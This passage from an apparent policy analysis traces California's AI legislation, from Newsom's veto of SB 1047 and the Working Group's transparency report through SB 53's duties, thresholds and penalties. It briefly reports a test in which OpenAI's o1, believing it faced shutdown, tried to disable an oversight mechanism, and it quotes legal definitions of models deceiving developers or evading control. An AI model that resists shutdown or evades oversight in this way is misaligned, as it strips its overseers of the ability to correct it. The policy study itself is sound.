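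The evidence for this remark is good. An advisory from the California Governor's Office confirms the date and place of the talk. Covington & Burling and Lazzaro, writing in Fortune, both took the quotation from the news site TechCrunch. Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He's Concerned About 'Chilling Effect' of AI Bill* (2024), published the same day, also reported the "chilling effect" but described it as an effect on AI development in general, so the words about open source rest on TechCrunch's report.

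The legislature had passed the final text almost three weeks before Newsom's remark. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) reported that supporters said the amendments had largely resolved the worries about open source. Newsom's remark suggests that they had not convinced him by then, so it is unlikely that he left open source out of his veto message because he thought the problem was solved.

The *Open Letter* asking Newsom to veto the bill had used similar language. It warned that SB 1047 would "stifle open-source AI development" and have a "chilling effect" on investment, and its list of signatures was updated the day before the talk. Newsom may have read it, but "chilling effect" is a common phrase in arguments about regulation, so the similar wording is weak evidence that he did.

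He gave other reasons at the same event. "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that," he said of California's lead in AI, according to Bloomberg. He also said he was weighing which risks were demonstrable and which were hypothetical, a distinction he made again in his veto message.

Newsom still presented himself as undecided. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024), he described watching two AI experts argue backstage about whether he should sign. He told the paper that the outcome of a bill like this depends on how persuasive "the last person on the call was". He may have been joking, but the remark hardly suggests that a single argument had settled the matter.

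### The lobbying

Opponents lobbied Newsom openly. The National Venture Capital Association, a trade group for start-up investors, sent him a letter on 12 September asking for a veto (NVCA, 2024). Politico's *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* (White and Korte, 2024) reported that the investors Marc Andreessen, Garry Tan and Ron Conway fought the bill, and that its opponents hired lobbying firms, some of whose leaders had ties to the governor. Transformer's opinion piece *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* named one of these lobbyists as Jason Kinney, a Newsom confidant working for Andreessen Horowitz.

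The Los Angeles Times found that Conway and several other technology executives and investors had each given more than $100,000 to Newsom's campaign against a recall attempt. It also reported that Facebook and Google spent nearly $800,000 lobbying the state in the first half of 2024. That sum covered dozens of other policies as well as SB 1047, so it doesn't show how much they spent on this bill.

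Supporters lobbied too. Elon Musk backed the bill, and more than 125 people in the entertainment industry signed a letter urging Newsom to approve it. KQED's *California Blinks* reported that industry insiders on both sides lobbied his office heavily.

The idea that donors or presidential ambitions decided the veto is an inference. Catie Stewart, a consultant who had worked for Wiener, told White and Korte that a politician considering a run for president would be afraid to anger technology donors. Kim-Mai Cutler, an investor, thought Newsom was unlikely to defy so much organised local opposition from an industry that drives the state's income tax revenue. Zvi Mowshowitz did not believe Newsom really found the bill too narrow, and thought he had acted for his own political benefit. These explanations are plausible, but none of the three claimed to have heard them from Newsom.

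Newsom did not always side with the tech industry, and his spokesman rejected the idea that he had to be either its friend or its enemy. The same year, Newsom signed a law restricting "addictive feeds" for children over the opposition of the Chamber of Progress and NetChoice, which had both opposed SB 1047.

Even if lobbying did decide the veto, it would be hard to credit any one argument, because the same opponents had complained about open source, costs to start-ups, federal authority and California's economy. Roll Call (2024) reported that Andreessen thanked Newsom afterwards for siding with economic growth and "freedom to compute".

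### Wiener's response

In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, a statement from his office, Wiener called the veto a setback for public oversight of large companies. He said it left developers of extremely powerful technology with no binding federal or state restrictions, since their voluntary commitments were unenforceable. He also said Newsom's criticisms conflicted, implying that the bill "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far". He called any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd".

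Newsom's two objections are in tension but do not quite contradict each other, because a law can cover too few models and still demand too much of those it covers. He could consistently have wanted lighter duties for more developers, but he did not specify which duties were too heavy or which smaller models he wanted to include.

Wiener also objected to the timing of Newsom's criticisms, which he said he would have welcomed while he could still change the bill. He told KQED that the governor's office had not engaged with his office while the legislature was considering the bill. If so, Newsom's office never asked him to lower the threshold or restore the provision on similar capabilities, either of which would have addressed the veto's main argument.

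A day before he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom rejected a bill requiring human operators in driverless trucks and wrote that he had offered amendments that were not accepted, the Los Angeles Times reported. His SB 1047 message contains no similar statement. This makes it less likely that the bill's treatment of small models was his main concern, although he may have settled on that objection only after the legislature had finished.

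Wiener promised to work with Newsom's expert group when the legislature returned in 2025. He told White and Korte that the bill's failure would be "a win in the long run" if it led to a policy that protected the public and promoted innovation.

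## The expert report that recommended transparency

The expert group Wiener promised to work with was the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li, Jennifer Tour Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to lead it in September 2024, less than two months after Li publicly opposed SB 1047. He wanted a report to help California support the use of generative AI and choose guardrails against its material risks. The co-leads focused on the most capable models and took no position on any particular bill.

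Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment were the report's lead writers. Joseph Gonzalez, who had signed the letter asking Newsom to veto SB 1047, was a senior advisor. The draft's reviewers included Ion Stoica, who had also signed the letter, and Yoshua Bengio and Lawrence Lessig, who had both supported the bill. The group therefore heard from both sides, though reviewing the draft did not mean endorsing it.

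In December 2024 the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models (2024) announced plans to publish a draft report, invite comments and finish by the following summer. It released the draft on 18 March 2025 and asked for comments by 8 April. It received more than 60, and academics, businesses and nonprofit groups each supplied at least a quarter of them. The group published the final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, on 17 June. The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025) recommended the report to policymakers in California and across the country.

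### Why the group recommended transparency

The Working Group started from a dilemma described in an international scientific report that Bengio had led. If lawmakers act before they have good evidence, their rules may be useless or unnecessary. If they wait for the evidence, they may be too late to prevent the harm. The group's answer was to pass laws that produce evidence:

1. Developers know more than anyone else about the risks of their models, and they publish only part of what they know.
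2. Without that information, lawmakers and the public can't tell which risks are serious or whether companies are managing them.
3. The law should therefore make developers publish more, and give outsiders ways to check it.
4. Lawmakers can later base stricter rules on what they learn, if it turns out that they need any.

The group relied mainly on the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index to show that companies disclose too little. The index scores 14 large developers on what they make public. They averaged 47 percent for information about risks, 31 percent for how they reduce those risks, and 15 percent for what happens once people use their models. The index measures disclosure, so a low score doesn't show that a company is hiding anything dangerous. Bommasani is also the index's first author, so it is a less independent source than it might appear.

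The group's best evidence of growing danger came from the companies' own publications. OpenAI wrote that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early-warning threshold for help with cyberattacks.

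The companies published these findings without a California law requiring it, so a critic could conclude that the state didn't need one. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2025), a civil liberties group, gave a good answer in its comments on the draft: companies can abandon voluntary promises when competition gets tougher, and some had recently begun to disclose less. Their results are also hard to compare because each company chooses its own tests. But the center also cited figures showing that voluntary disclosure had been improving, with developers meeting an average of 37 of the transparency index's 100 criteria in October 2023 and 58 in May 2024.

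The Working Group wanted more disclosure about how developers obtain training data, manage risks, protect unreleased weights from theft, and test models before release, and about how people use the models afterwards. It expected this to cost little because developers already produce much of the information for their own use. Developers could send sensitive commercial details to the government instead of publishing them, and could warn affected companies about a specific vulnerability before announcing it.

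The group summed up its approach as "trust but verify". Outside researchers would have legal protection to test models, because many companies' terms of service let the company ban people who look for safety flaws. The law would also protect employees who reported dangers, perhaps even when nobody had broken a law. For example, it might be legal for a company to release a model in breach of its own safety policy.

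Finally, developers would have to report certain harmful incidents to the state, while users could report them voluntarily. The group recommended starting with a short, precise list of harms so that officials would not get more reports than they could handle. Agencies that already regulate the relevant field could then act on the reports, often without new powers.

Lawmakers later repeated the group's list of key instruments for transparency almost word for word in the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), but left out third-party evaluations.

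### Tobacco and oil

The group used historical cases to show what can happen when companies know more about a danger than the public does. Studies in the 1950s linked smoking to lung cancer. Tobacco companies confirmed the danger in their own research, but in public they emphasised doubt and supported organisations that called for more studies. They also lobbied successfully to limit the first warning on cigarette packets, introduced in 1966, to a single line. Lawsuits eventually revealed what the companies had known, and a 1998 settlement cost them an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over its first 25 years.

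The tobacco case supports independent checks more than it supports disclosure alone. Outside scientists had already published strong evidence linking smoking to cancer in the 1950s, and the U.S. Surgeon General confirmed the link in 1964. Earlier access to the companies' files would have made their denials harder to sustain, but smokers and lawmakers already had good reasons for concern. The group acknowledged this, writing that transparency was necessary but insufficient because companies can distort evidence that is already public.

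A 1968 study for the American Petroleum Institute warned of melting ice caps and rising seas, and researchers at ExxonMobil later predicted global warming fairly accurately, but the industry emphasised uncertainty in public. Because most of the damage still lay in the future, the group used the oil industry's history to argue that predictions from models and simulations count as evidence.

This argument was relevant to Newsom, who had distinguished between demonstrable and hypothetical risks. In one test the group cited, OpenAI's o1 model was led to believe that it would be shut down, and it tried to switch off an oversight mechanism in 5 percent of cases. Nobody was harmed, and the group did not think such results showed an immediate danger, but it thought lawmakers should consider them without waiting for an accident.

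Some commenters objected that AI companies had been much more cooperative than tobacco and oil companies. The group said it was not accusing AI companies of the same motives. Its argument requires only that developers know more than the public and could lose money by revealing what they know.

### What the group wrote about open models

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* contains one paragraph about open models, in its chapter on transparency. The Working Group wrote that these models are often associated with benefits to innovation, competition, privacy and science, but may be easier for malicious people to misuse. It also distinguished openness from transparency: published weights let researchers inspect a model, but don't show how the developer tested it or decided that it was safe. Developers of open-weight models still scored higher on average on the transparency index, especially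 for information about how they built their models.

The group noted that the European Union's AI Act exempts open models from its transparency duties unless they pose systemic risk. It did not say whether California should copy this exemption.

It made one practical suggestion, about measuring how widely people use open models, which their developers have trouble tracking. Websites that offer models for download could publish download figures, and companies that run models for customers could report numbers of queries or users. These figures would help show which models matter most to the economy, but they would be less useful for catching misuse, since an attacker needs only one download.

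The group discussed modified copies of models briefly, mainly in a footnote. It suggested that lawmakers might want different obligations for the original developer and for someone who modifies the model, and said that how the rules treat such copies is essential to keeping them proportionate. But it did not propose a threshold for separating the two, like SB 1047's 3 × 10^25 FLOP. It also did not discuss who should be liable for harm done with an altered copy, what to do about people who fine-tune away a model's refusals, or whether developers should be able to shut models down. SB 1047's supporters and the open-source groups had disagreed mainly about these issues.

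The group recommended that lawmakers focus on marginal risk, as many open-source advocates wanted. It defined this as risk beyond what society "is accustomed to from prior technologies", such as search engines, rather than risk beyond that of existing AI models. Under this definition, a developer could not excuse a release by pointing out that a rival had published something nearly as dangerous. SB 1047's comparison with public information had similarly excluded other covered models.

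However, the word "accustomed" makes the definition less firm than it looks. After a few years of powerful open-weight models, someone could argue that society had become accustomed to them too. Some commenters found the term "marginal risk" confusing, and the final wording does not settle whether that argument would hold.

### Comments on open models and the changes to the draft

The AI Alliance's *Feedback on the Draft Report by Joint California Policy Working Group* complained that the draft had considered open source only in "the narrow context of transparency". The coalition wanted the working group to present open development as a way to address broader concerns about AI, and pointed to the European exemption. It also questioned whether new rules were needed, since existing laws could often apply to AI.

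The Alliance argued that risk depends on how people use a model. For example, summarising a restaurant menu is much less risky than summarising a patient's symptoms, even if the same model does both. The Alliance feared that developers would have to "micromanage" what other companies did with their models. The medical example is a good reason to make a hospital responsible for the tools it chooses, but it doesn't address Russell and colleagues' point about attackers who ignore the law.

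The Alliance also listed five sets of open models, with uses including semiconductor manufacturing, materials science and earth observation. These examples show how much scientists can gain from open release. But most are specialised tools, so they offer little evidence about whether publishing the weights of the most capable general models would be safe.

Arnold and Bernardo (2025) of the Institute for Law & AI proposed a compromise in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*. They suggested that lawmakers could exempt open-source systems for now, because their benefits clearly exceeded their harms, but keep the power to end the exemption. To restrict such a system, the state would have to show that the system materially increased marginal risk in a specific category, that milder measures would not be enough, and that the restriction was narrow.

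That would protect open developers from speculative rules, but the evidence might emerge only after a dangerous model was public. The state could not recall that model, even if it regulated later releases.

Arnold and Bernardo also gave more guidance on modified copies of models than the Working Group did. They thought that a single set of paperwork could often cover several similar models, but that rules meant to prevent a particular harm might work only if they covered modified copies. On this view, a law could ignore a fine-tuned copy for reporting purposes but still cover it in a safety rule.

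According to CalMatters (2025), the draft report already suggested encouraging developers to disclose risks and vulnerabilities to people making their own versions of the models. The Working Group wrote in its list of changes that the final report had a stronger discussion of openness in relation to transparency and now mentioned the difficulty of regulating modified models proportionately.

Neither change gave the Alliance what it had asked for. The final report still discusses open models mainly in connection with transparency. The group listed their governance among the topics outside its scope, so it left open whether open-weight models need different rules. It noted that many commenters saw both benefits and risks and recommended the National Telecommunications and Information Administration's report as a starting point.

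### Which developers a law should cover

Newsom had objected that SB 1047 selected models by cost and computing power instead of by their actual risks. The Working Group considered four ways to decide whom a law should cover.

| Basis for the threshold | Example | The group's view |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Number of employees | Generally undesirable, because small companies can build influential and risky models |
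| The cost of the model | Training compute | Not enough alone, but useful as a first filter |
| The model's capabilities | Results of tests for help with cyberattacks | Promising, but it is unclear which tests to trust |
| The model's effects | Number of business users | Promising, but developers may lack the figures, especially for open models |

The group agreed with much of Newsom's criticism. It noted the weaknesses that defenders of compute thresholds had already accepted, and added that training compute doesn't reflect how developers distribute a model or how many people use it.

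But the group, like Heim and Koessler, still saw an advantage in using compute, because developers can estimate it before training begins. It added that nobody can measure a model's effects until after release. A law that requires precautions during training has to identify the developer before anyone knows how dangerous the model will be. The group preferred to match each threshold to the purpose of the rule, which would often mean using several thresholds.

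This advice is harder to follow for open-weight models. A threshold based on the number of users would take effect only after the weights were public, and counting the users might be impossible. A threshold based on capabilities would work better, because the developer can test the model before releasing it. The developer would still have to estimate what the model could do after someone else fine-tuned it, as OpenAI tried to do with gpt-oss.

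The group argued against thresholds based on characteristics of the developer, such as revenue or staff. Its main examples were DeepSeek, a small Chinese company with an influential open-weight model, and leading American developers that employ relatively few people. It accepted that such thresholds could make sense if the aim was to protect start-ups. SB 53 later combined a revenue test with a compute threshold.

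The group also wanted lawmakers to be able to change both the threshold values and what the thresholds measure. Arnold and Bernardo had urged it to stress this, saying that SB 1047's final text allowed no updates to its definitions except to adjust for inflation. In fact, the bill let a state agency revise its computing thresholds from 2027. The Working Group also misdescribed SB 1047, giving its threshold as $100 million in training costs and leaving out the 10^26 FLOP test.

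Newsom's veto message had called for an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI. A California State Assembly analysis of SB 53 quotes that phrase and describes the Working Group's use of empirical research, case studies and modelling. But the group mostly collected other people's results and did not forecast when models would become dangerous. It gave Newsom better reasons to doubt compute as a measure of risk, but no ready-made alternative.

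### What disclosure can prevent

Publishing a worrying test result protects people only if someone acts on it. The company might delay the model, customers might choose another one, or officials might intervene. The Working Group expected competition to prompt some of this action. If everyone can see which developers take safety seriously, each developer has a reason to improve, which the group called a "race to the top". A bank choosing a supplier might plausibly favor a safer developer, but someone seeking help with an attack may prefer the model with the weakest safeguards.

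The group knew that some scholars dismiss such policies as "transparency washing", or disclosure without real change. It replied that public disclosure lets journalists, researchers and campaigners put pressure on companies, and that governments should plan how they will use the information. This is sensible advice, but the group did not supply such a plan, nor did it specify which test results should stop a release or who should have the power to stop it.

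The Center for Democracy & Technology supported transparency but warned that vague requirements would produce token disclosures and take political attention away from better proposals. It wanted companies to publish enough detail for independent experts to repeat their tests, and to explain how they decide that a model is safe enough to release. It also suggested regular reports, because many small updates can add up to a considerable change in a model even if none seems important on its own.

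The centre's criticism that mattered most for open-weight models was that the draft left out independent testing before release. The final report added that states could use federal AI institutes to run standardised evaluations. But the group still did not recommend that developers give outsiders access before release, so independent experts might first see a model on the day its weights became public.

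Suppose an expert discovers a week after a model's release that the developer's tests missed a way to get help making a pathogen. The share of the possible harm that disclosure prevents can be written as

D × A × R,

where D is the chance that disclosure leads someone to find the danger, A is the chance that someone then acts, and R is the share of the harm that can still be prevented. For a hosted model, R might be 0.9, because the developer can block the requests. If D is 0.5 and A is 0.6, disclosure prevents 27 percent of the harm. For an open-weight model, R might be only 0.2, since other people keep their copies, and the result falls to 6 percent.

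These numbers are invented and don't account for one advantage of open release. Anyone can study published weights without the developer's permission, which should raise D. If D rises to 0.8, disclosure prevents about 10 percent of the harm, which is better but still well below the figure for the hosted model. R is above zero for open weights because a warning gives defenders time to prepare and may persuade the developer to withhold its next model.

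The Working Group offered no solution to the problem of recalling released weights, though its history of the internet described a close parallel. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program meant to count the machines connected to the network. It spread out of his control and compromised 5 to 10 percent of them within a day. The group concluded that designers should build in safety early. For open weights, that lesson would favour disclosure and outside testing before release, while the developer can still decide to withhold them.

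Incident reports have a similar limitation, because a developer can't report misuse it never sees. For open-weight models, the state would depend more on reports from users and victims. The group also suggested that developers who tested their models thoroughly and published a summary might be excused from some mandatory reporting. That could reward careful testing, but incident reports are most valuable when the tests have missed something.

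Lawsuits could give companies a reason to act on what they disclose. *LawAI's Comments on the Draft Report* (Arnold, Bullock and colleagues, 2025) called it "a risky bet" to shield developers from ordinary liability while the size of the risks was uncertain. In its final report, the Working Group clarified that the legal protection it proposed was for outside researchers, not AI companies. But it expected companies with good, independently verified safety practices to face fewer lawsuits.

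If a company published a test result warning of a danger and then openly released the model's weights anyway, victims could use the report in court to show that the company knew. That risk gives the company a reason to be careful, but also a reason to test less or write more vaguely. The group's proposals for outside testing and whistleblower protection therefore matter as much as publication.

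## How SB 53 was written and what it requires

When the Working Group published its final report in June 2025, SB 53 had already passed the Senate, but it was still a small bill. It protected AI developers' employees who reported serious dangers, and it created a consortium to plan CalCompute, the public computing cluster. SB 1047 had contained versions of both provisions, and neither caused much dispute. Three Senate committees approved SB 53 with no votes against it, according to the legislative record in Plural Policy's *SB 53* (2025).

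On 8 July, Wiener added the duties to publish and report. A week earlier, the US Senate had voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposal that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their own AI laws for up to ten years. The risk of another attempt remained while the legislature worked on SB 53.

### The July amendments

Wiener said the new duties drew on the Working Group's report. They would apply to any "large developer", then defined as anyone who had trained a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 FLOP. These developers would have to publish a safety and security protocol, publish a report with each new model, and tell the Attorney General about critical safety incidents within 15 days.

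The safety and security protocol came from SB 1047, where it was part of a developer's duty to take reasonable care. SB 53 instead let developers choose their own precautions, as long as they described them.

The Assembly's privacy committee then proposed further changes, which Wiener accepted. *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (July 8, 2025)* gives the committee's reasons (Bennett, 2025).

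| Committee amendment | Reason | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the capability thresholds used to judge risk | OpenAI and Google already used such thresholds, and outsiders could test models against them | Kept for large developers |
| Disclose whether the developer can shut down copies it controls | None given for the disclosure itself | Dropped |
| Cover only developers with annual revenue above $100 million | Compute alone was an imperfect test, and smaller start-ups needed protection | Raised to $500 million, with lighter duties below that |
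| Report imminent dangers within 24 hours | Law enforcement could respond faster than the Attorney General | Kept |
| Hire outside auditors every year from 2030 | Developers should not be the only judges of their own work | Dropped |
| Set penalties of up to $10 million | The bill had left the amounts blank | Cut to $1 million |

The open-source objection directly affected SB 53's wording in the shutdown amendment. Bennett wrote that the disclosure would apply only to developers who kept control of their models, because nobody could fully shut down an open-weight model. He stressed that the bill, unlike SB 1047, did not require anyone to have a shutdown capability. A developer could have complied by stating that it had none.

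The final law dropped even this mild duty. Large developers must describe how they respond to critical safety incidents, but they do not have to say whether they can shut a model down.

### Why the audits came and went

SB 1047 had required annual audits, and so did the RAISE Act, a similar bill that New York's legislature had just passed. Bennett also cited the Working Group's support for independent evaluation, and compared developers who assess themselves to students who grade their own exams. The committee chose 2030 as the starting date to give the new auditing industry time to grow.

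The auditors would have checked whether a developer had followed its own protocol, and whether the protocol was clear enough for anyone to tell. This is narrower than testing a model for dangerous abilities. A developer could have passed the audit by following a weak protocol.

The bill lost its audit requirement on 2 September, judging by the successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). Four days earlier, the Assembly Appropriations Committee had voted to pass the bill with amendments. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September, lists the removal among the changes that answered "opposition concerns", but names nobody who asked for it. The business groups' letters that Bennett quoted in July do not mention audits, because the bill did not yet require them.

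The audits would have applied to both open and closed developers, and an auditor can check a company's records whether or not the company has published its weights. The open-source objection therefore does little to explain why the legislature dropped the audit requirement.

### The September rewrite

The biggest changes came on 5 September, a week before the Assembly's final vote. Many of them match requests that the California Chamber of Commerce and other trade associations had made in July, in a letter that Bennett quoted at length. The legislature gave them much of what they wanted:

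- The bill now covered only models above the compute threshold, instead of every general-purpose model that a large developer made.
- The Attorney General lost the power to redefine who was covered. The Department of Technology would instead recommend changes to the legislature each year.
- Developers could describe their safety practices in less detail and put the report on each new model into a model card, the technical summary that many already published.
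- Contractors lost the whistleblower protection.
- An untrue statement no longer broke the law if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time.

The trade associations had also wanted 60 days to correct a violation before facing a penalty. The July amendments allowed 30 days for minor violations, but the final law has no correction period.

They also failed to get the change that mattered most to open-weight developers. In July they argued that developers could not report incidents involving systems they did not control, and asked the legislature to clarify who was responsible for modified models. In a September letter that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted, they asked again for a clear statement that a developer's duties did not extend to models that unaffiliated parties had substantially modified.

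The legislature did not add that statement, and the committee gave no reason. But an exemption was less urgent than it would have been under SB 1047, because SB 53 did not ban the release of a dangerous model or require developers to prevent harm from other people's copies.

### Where the $500 million line came from

The revenue test began in July as the committee's $100 million threshold. Bennett traced that figure to Anthropic's 7 July proposal for a transparency law. The committee adopted the figure to avoid burdening smaller start-ups.

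The origin of the higher figure is less clear. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the increase to $500 million among the concessions to opponents, but did not say who had proposed it or why it chose that number. The trade associations are unlikely to have proposed it, because they objected to any test based on a developer's size and quoted the Working Group's warning against such tests.

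The September text divided developers of models above 10^26 FLOP into two groups, with the line at $500 million in revenue. Developers below that line still had to publish a short report on each model, report incidents and follow the whistleblower rules. The trade associations therefore overstated their case when they wrote that the bill covered these models only if the developer had at least $500 million in revenue.

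SB 53 changed which companies had the heaviest duties by replacing SB 1047's cost test with a revenue test. Suppose a start-up with $40 million in revenue spends $150 million on computing power to train a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. SB 1047 would have applied to it in full, but under SB 53 it has only the lighter duties. A company with $10 billion in revenue that trains a model with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP for $90 million has every duty under SB 53, though SB 1047 would not have covered the model because it cost less than $100 million.

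The law also counts the revenue of a developer's affiliates. The California Legislature's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines an affiliate as a person or company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or has the same controlling owner. A large company therefore can't avoid the heavier duties by training its models through a small subsidiary.

### Supporters and opponents

Anthropic supported SB 53. In a letter that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reproduced, it praised the bill for relying on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. The company wrote that it and other leading developers already did most of what the bill required, but that without a law, competition might tempt them to do less. This is a good argument for making voluntary practices compulsory. By that account, the bill also cost Anthropic little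 and made it harder for rivals to save money by disclosing less.

Anthropic added that SB 53 put the Working Group's principle of "trust but verify" into practice. That was only partly true by September, because the legislature had kept the requirement for disclosures but removed the audits, the main way for outsiders to check the disclosures.

The committee's September list of supporters and opponents does not include OpenAI, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz, Mozilla, EleutherAI, Hugging Face or the AI Alliance, but some of them commented elsewhere. In August, OpenAI wrote to Newsom asking California to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements in place of separate state rules, though it did not name SB 53. Meta called the law a positive step towards balanced regulation. Andreessen Horowitz's head of government affairs, Collin McCune, said the law had some thoughtful provisions for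 start-ups but objected that it still regulated how companies develop AI.

The open-source groups, which had campaigned publicly over SB 1047, are not on the list. Their absence suggests that SB 53 worried them less, but it doesn't show that they approved of it. The trade associations made the open-source argument instead, as one complaint among many.

The registered opponents included the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group. In its letter, the Chamber of Progress objected to a "$100,000,000 compute cost threshold", which was in SB 1047 but not SB 53, so part of the letter seems to describe the wrong bill. The letter still appeared in the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), the summary senators received before their final vote.

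The University of California supported SB 53, although researchers at seven of its campuses had publicly opposed SB 1047. The university stood to gain because the bill directed the CalCompute consortium to try to place its computing cluster there. The consortium has 14 members, must report by 1 January 2027, and can begin work only if the legislature funds it.

When Newsom signed SB 53, he said it struck a balance between protecting communities and letting the AI industry thrive. But the law leaves out the smaller models that he had faulted SB 1047 for ignoring. The trade associations had made this point in July, quoting his veto message. According to the findings in the bill's July text, models from smaller companies might one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law.

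### What counts as a catastrophic risk

Most of SB 53's duties concern "catastrophic risk", which the law defines narrowly. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
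- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The wording on human oversight greatly affects which cyberattacks the law covers. Suppose a criminal gang uses a model to write malicious software, reviews each step itself, and causes $2 billion in damage. The July text would have covered this case because it included models that could "conduct or assist in" a cyberattack. The attack probably falls outside the final text's definition because the gang supervised the model. SB 1047 would have covered the attack if it had hit critical infrastructure and the model had supplied precise instructions.

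The definition treats weapons differently. A model that gives a would-be terrorist expert help with a pathogen can pose a catastrophic risk even if the terrorist directs every step.

Like SB 1047, SB 53 excludes risks from information a model outputs if that information is already publicly available. But SB 53 doesn't count any foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data) as a public source, whereas SB 1047 let smaller models count. A developer therefore can't excuse dangerous output by showing that a smaller open-weight model already provides it. This makes SB 53 stricter on this point than SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, and further from the comparison with existing models that many open-source advocates wanted.

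### What each developer has to do

The law defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10^26 FLOP. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

| Subject | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers also |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | No duty | Publish a frontier AI framework, follow it and review it every year |
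| Each new model | Publish basic facts, intended uses and restrictions | Publish summaries of risk assessments and their results |
| Internal use | No duty | Send the state summaries of catastrophic risk |
| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days, and warn an authority within 24 hours of discovering an imminent danger | No extra duty |
| Public statements | Do not mislead people about catastrophic risk | Do not mislead people about following the framework |
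| Whistleblowers | Do not silence or punish covered employees | Provide an anonymous way to report concerns internally |

A large developer's frontier AI framework must explain how the company decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does to reduce the risk, and how it reviews those precautions before releasing the model or using it extensively in-house. It must also cover the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights, and the company's response to incidents. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that the bill sets no particular standards for any of this.

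The framework is still more than a disclosure, because the company must follow it. Suppose a company writes in its framework that it will not release any model that passes a certain biology test until outside experts have checked the safeguards. If it releases such a model without the check, it breaks the law.

The company can also change its framework, but it has to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days of making it. In the example, the company could drop the promise on 1 March, release the model on 2 March, and explain the change at the end of the month. The framework is therefore less effective against companies willing to abandon their promises publicly than against those that quietly ignore them.

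Every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. For smaller developers, the report contains mostly what a user would expect to find on a product page: a website, a way to contact the company, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses, and any general restrictions. Only large developers must also summarise their risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They can leave out trade secrets and information that would endanger security, but they must describe what they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

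A model can cause harm before any customer has access to it, for instance by bypassing the controls on the company's own computers. Each large developer must therefore send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. Developers do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose and report to the office. The July text would have made them publish these assessments, but the September amendments made the summaries confidential.

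**Incidents.** Every frontier developer has to report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer also has 24 hours to warn an appropriate authority, such as the police. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
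- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to produce that behaviour, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

In September, lawmakers added the requirement of death or injury to the third case. Under the July text, a developer would have had to report any theft of a model's weights. Now it doesn't have to if nobody is hurt. SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours. The change spares companies from reporting minor breaches, but it also removes the most useful warning, one that officials could act on before anyone used the stolen model.

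The Office of Emergency Services can accept a federal reporting rule in place of the state's if the federal rule is at least as strict. From 2027, the office will also publish an annual summary of incidents without naming the developers.

SB 53 protects whistleblowers whose work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, to the Attorney General, federal authorities or certain colleagues. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the person who used it monthly updates on the investigation.

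An engineer outside those safety roles does not have this protection, though California's general whistleblower law still covers employees who report illegal conduct. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection pointed out that removing contractors also excluded hired auditors and red-teamers, who try to make a model misbehave to find its flaws. Because SB 53 does not require audits, they are among the few outsiders likely to see a problem before release.

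### The maximum penalty

Section 22757.15 of California's Business and Professions Code sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation for a large frontier developer that fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident, or fails to follow its own framework. The amount depends on how serious the violation is, and only the Attorney General can sue for it.

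Summaries that give the maximum penalty as $10 million describe the July amendments. That version would have allowed penalties of up to $1 million for a first knowing violation that created a material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe, and up to $10 million for each later one. The September amendments replaced the whole scale of penalties with the single limit.

The section applies only to large frontier developers, so a smaller frontier developer that hides an incident breaks the law but can't be fined under this section. The Attorney General might be able to use California's general law against unlawful business practices, and employees can still go to court over retaliation.

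SB 53's penalties are much lower than SB 1047's for a disaster but easier to impose for a minor breach. Under SB 1047, a first fine for the $150 million model in the earlier example could have reached $15 million, but only after harm or an imminent threat. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation and lets the Attorney General seek one from a large developer for publishing a report late.

### The two bills compared

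SB 53 created fewer new duties than its reputation as a transparency law suggests, because SB 1047 would also have required developers to publish their safety plans and report incidents. The last column shows what happened to each feature of SB 1047 and which features are new.

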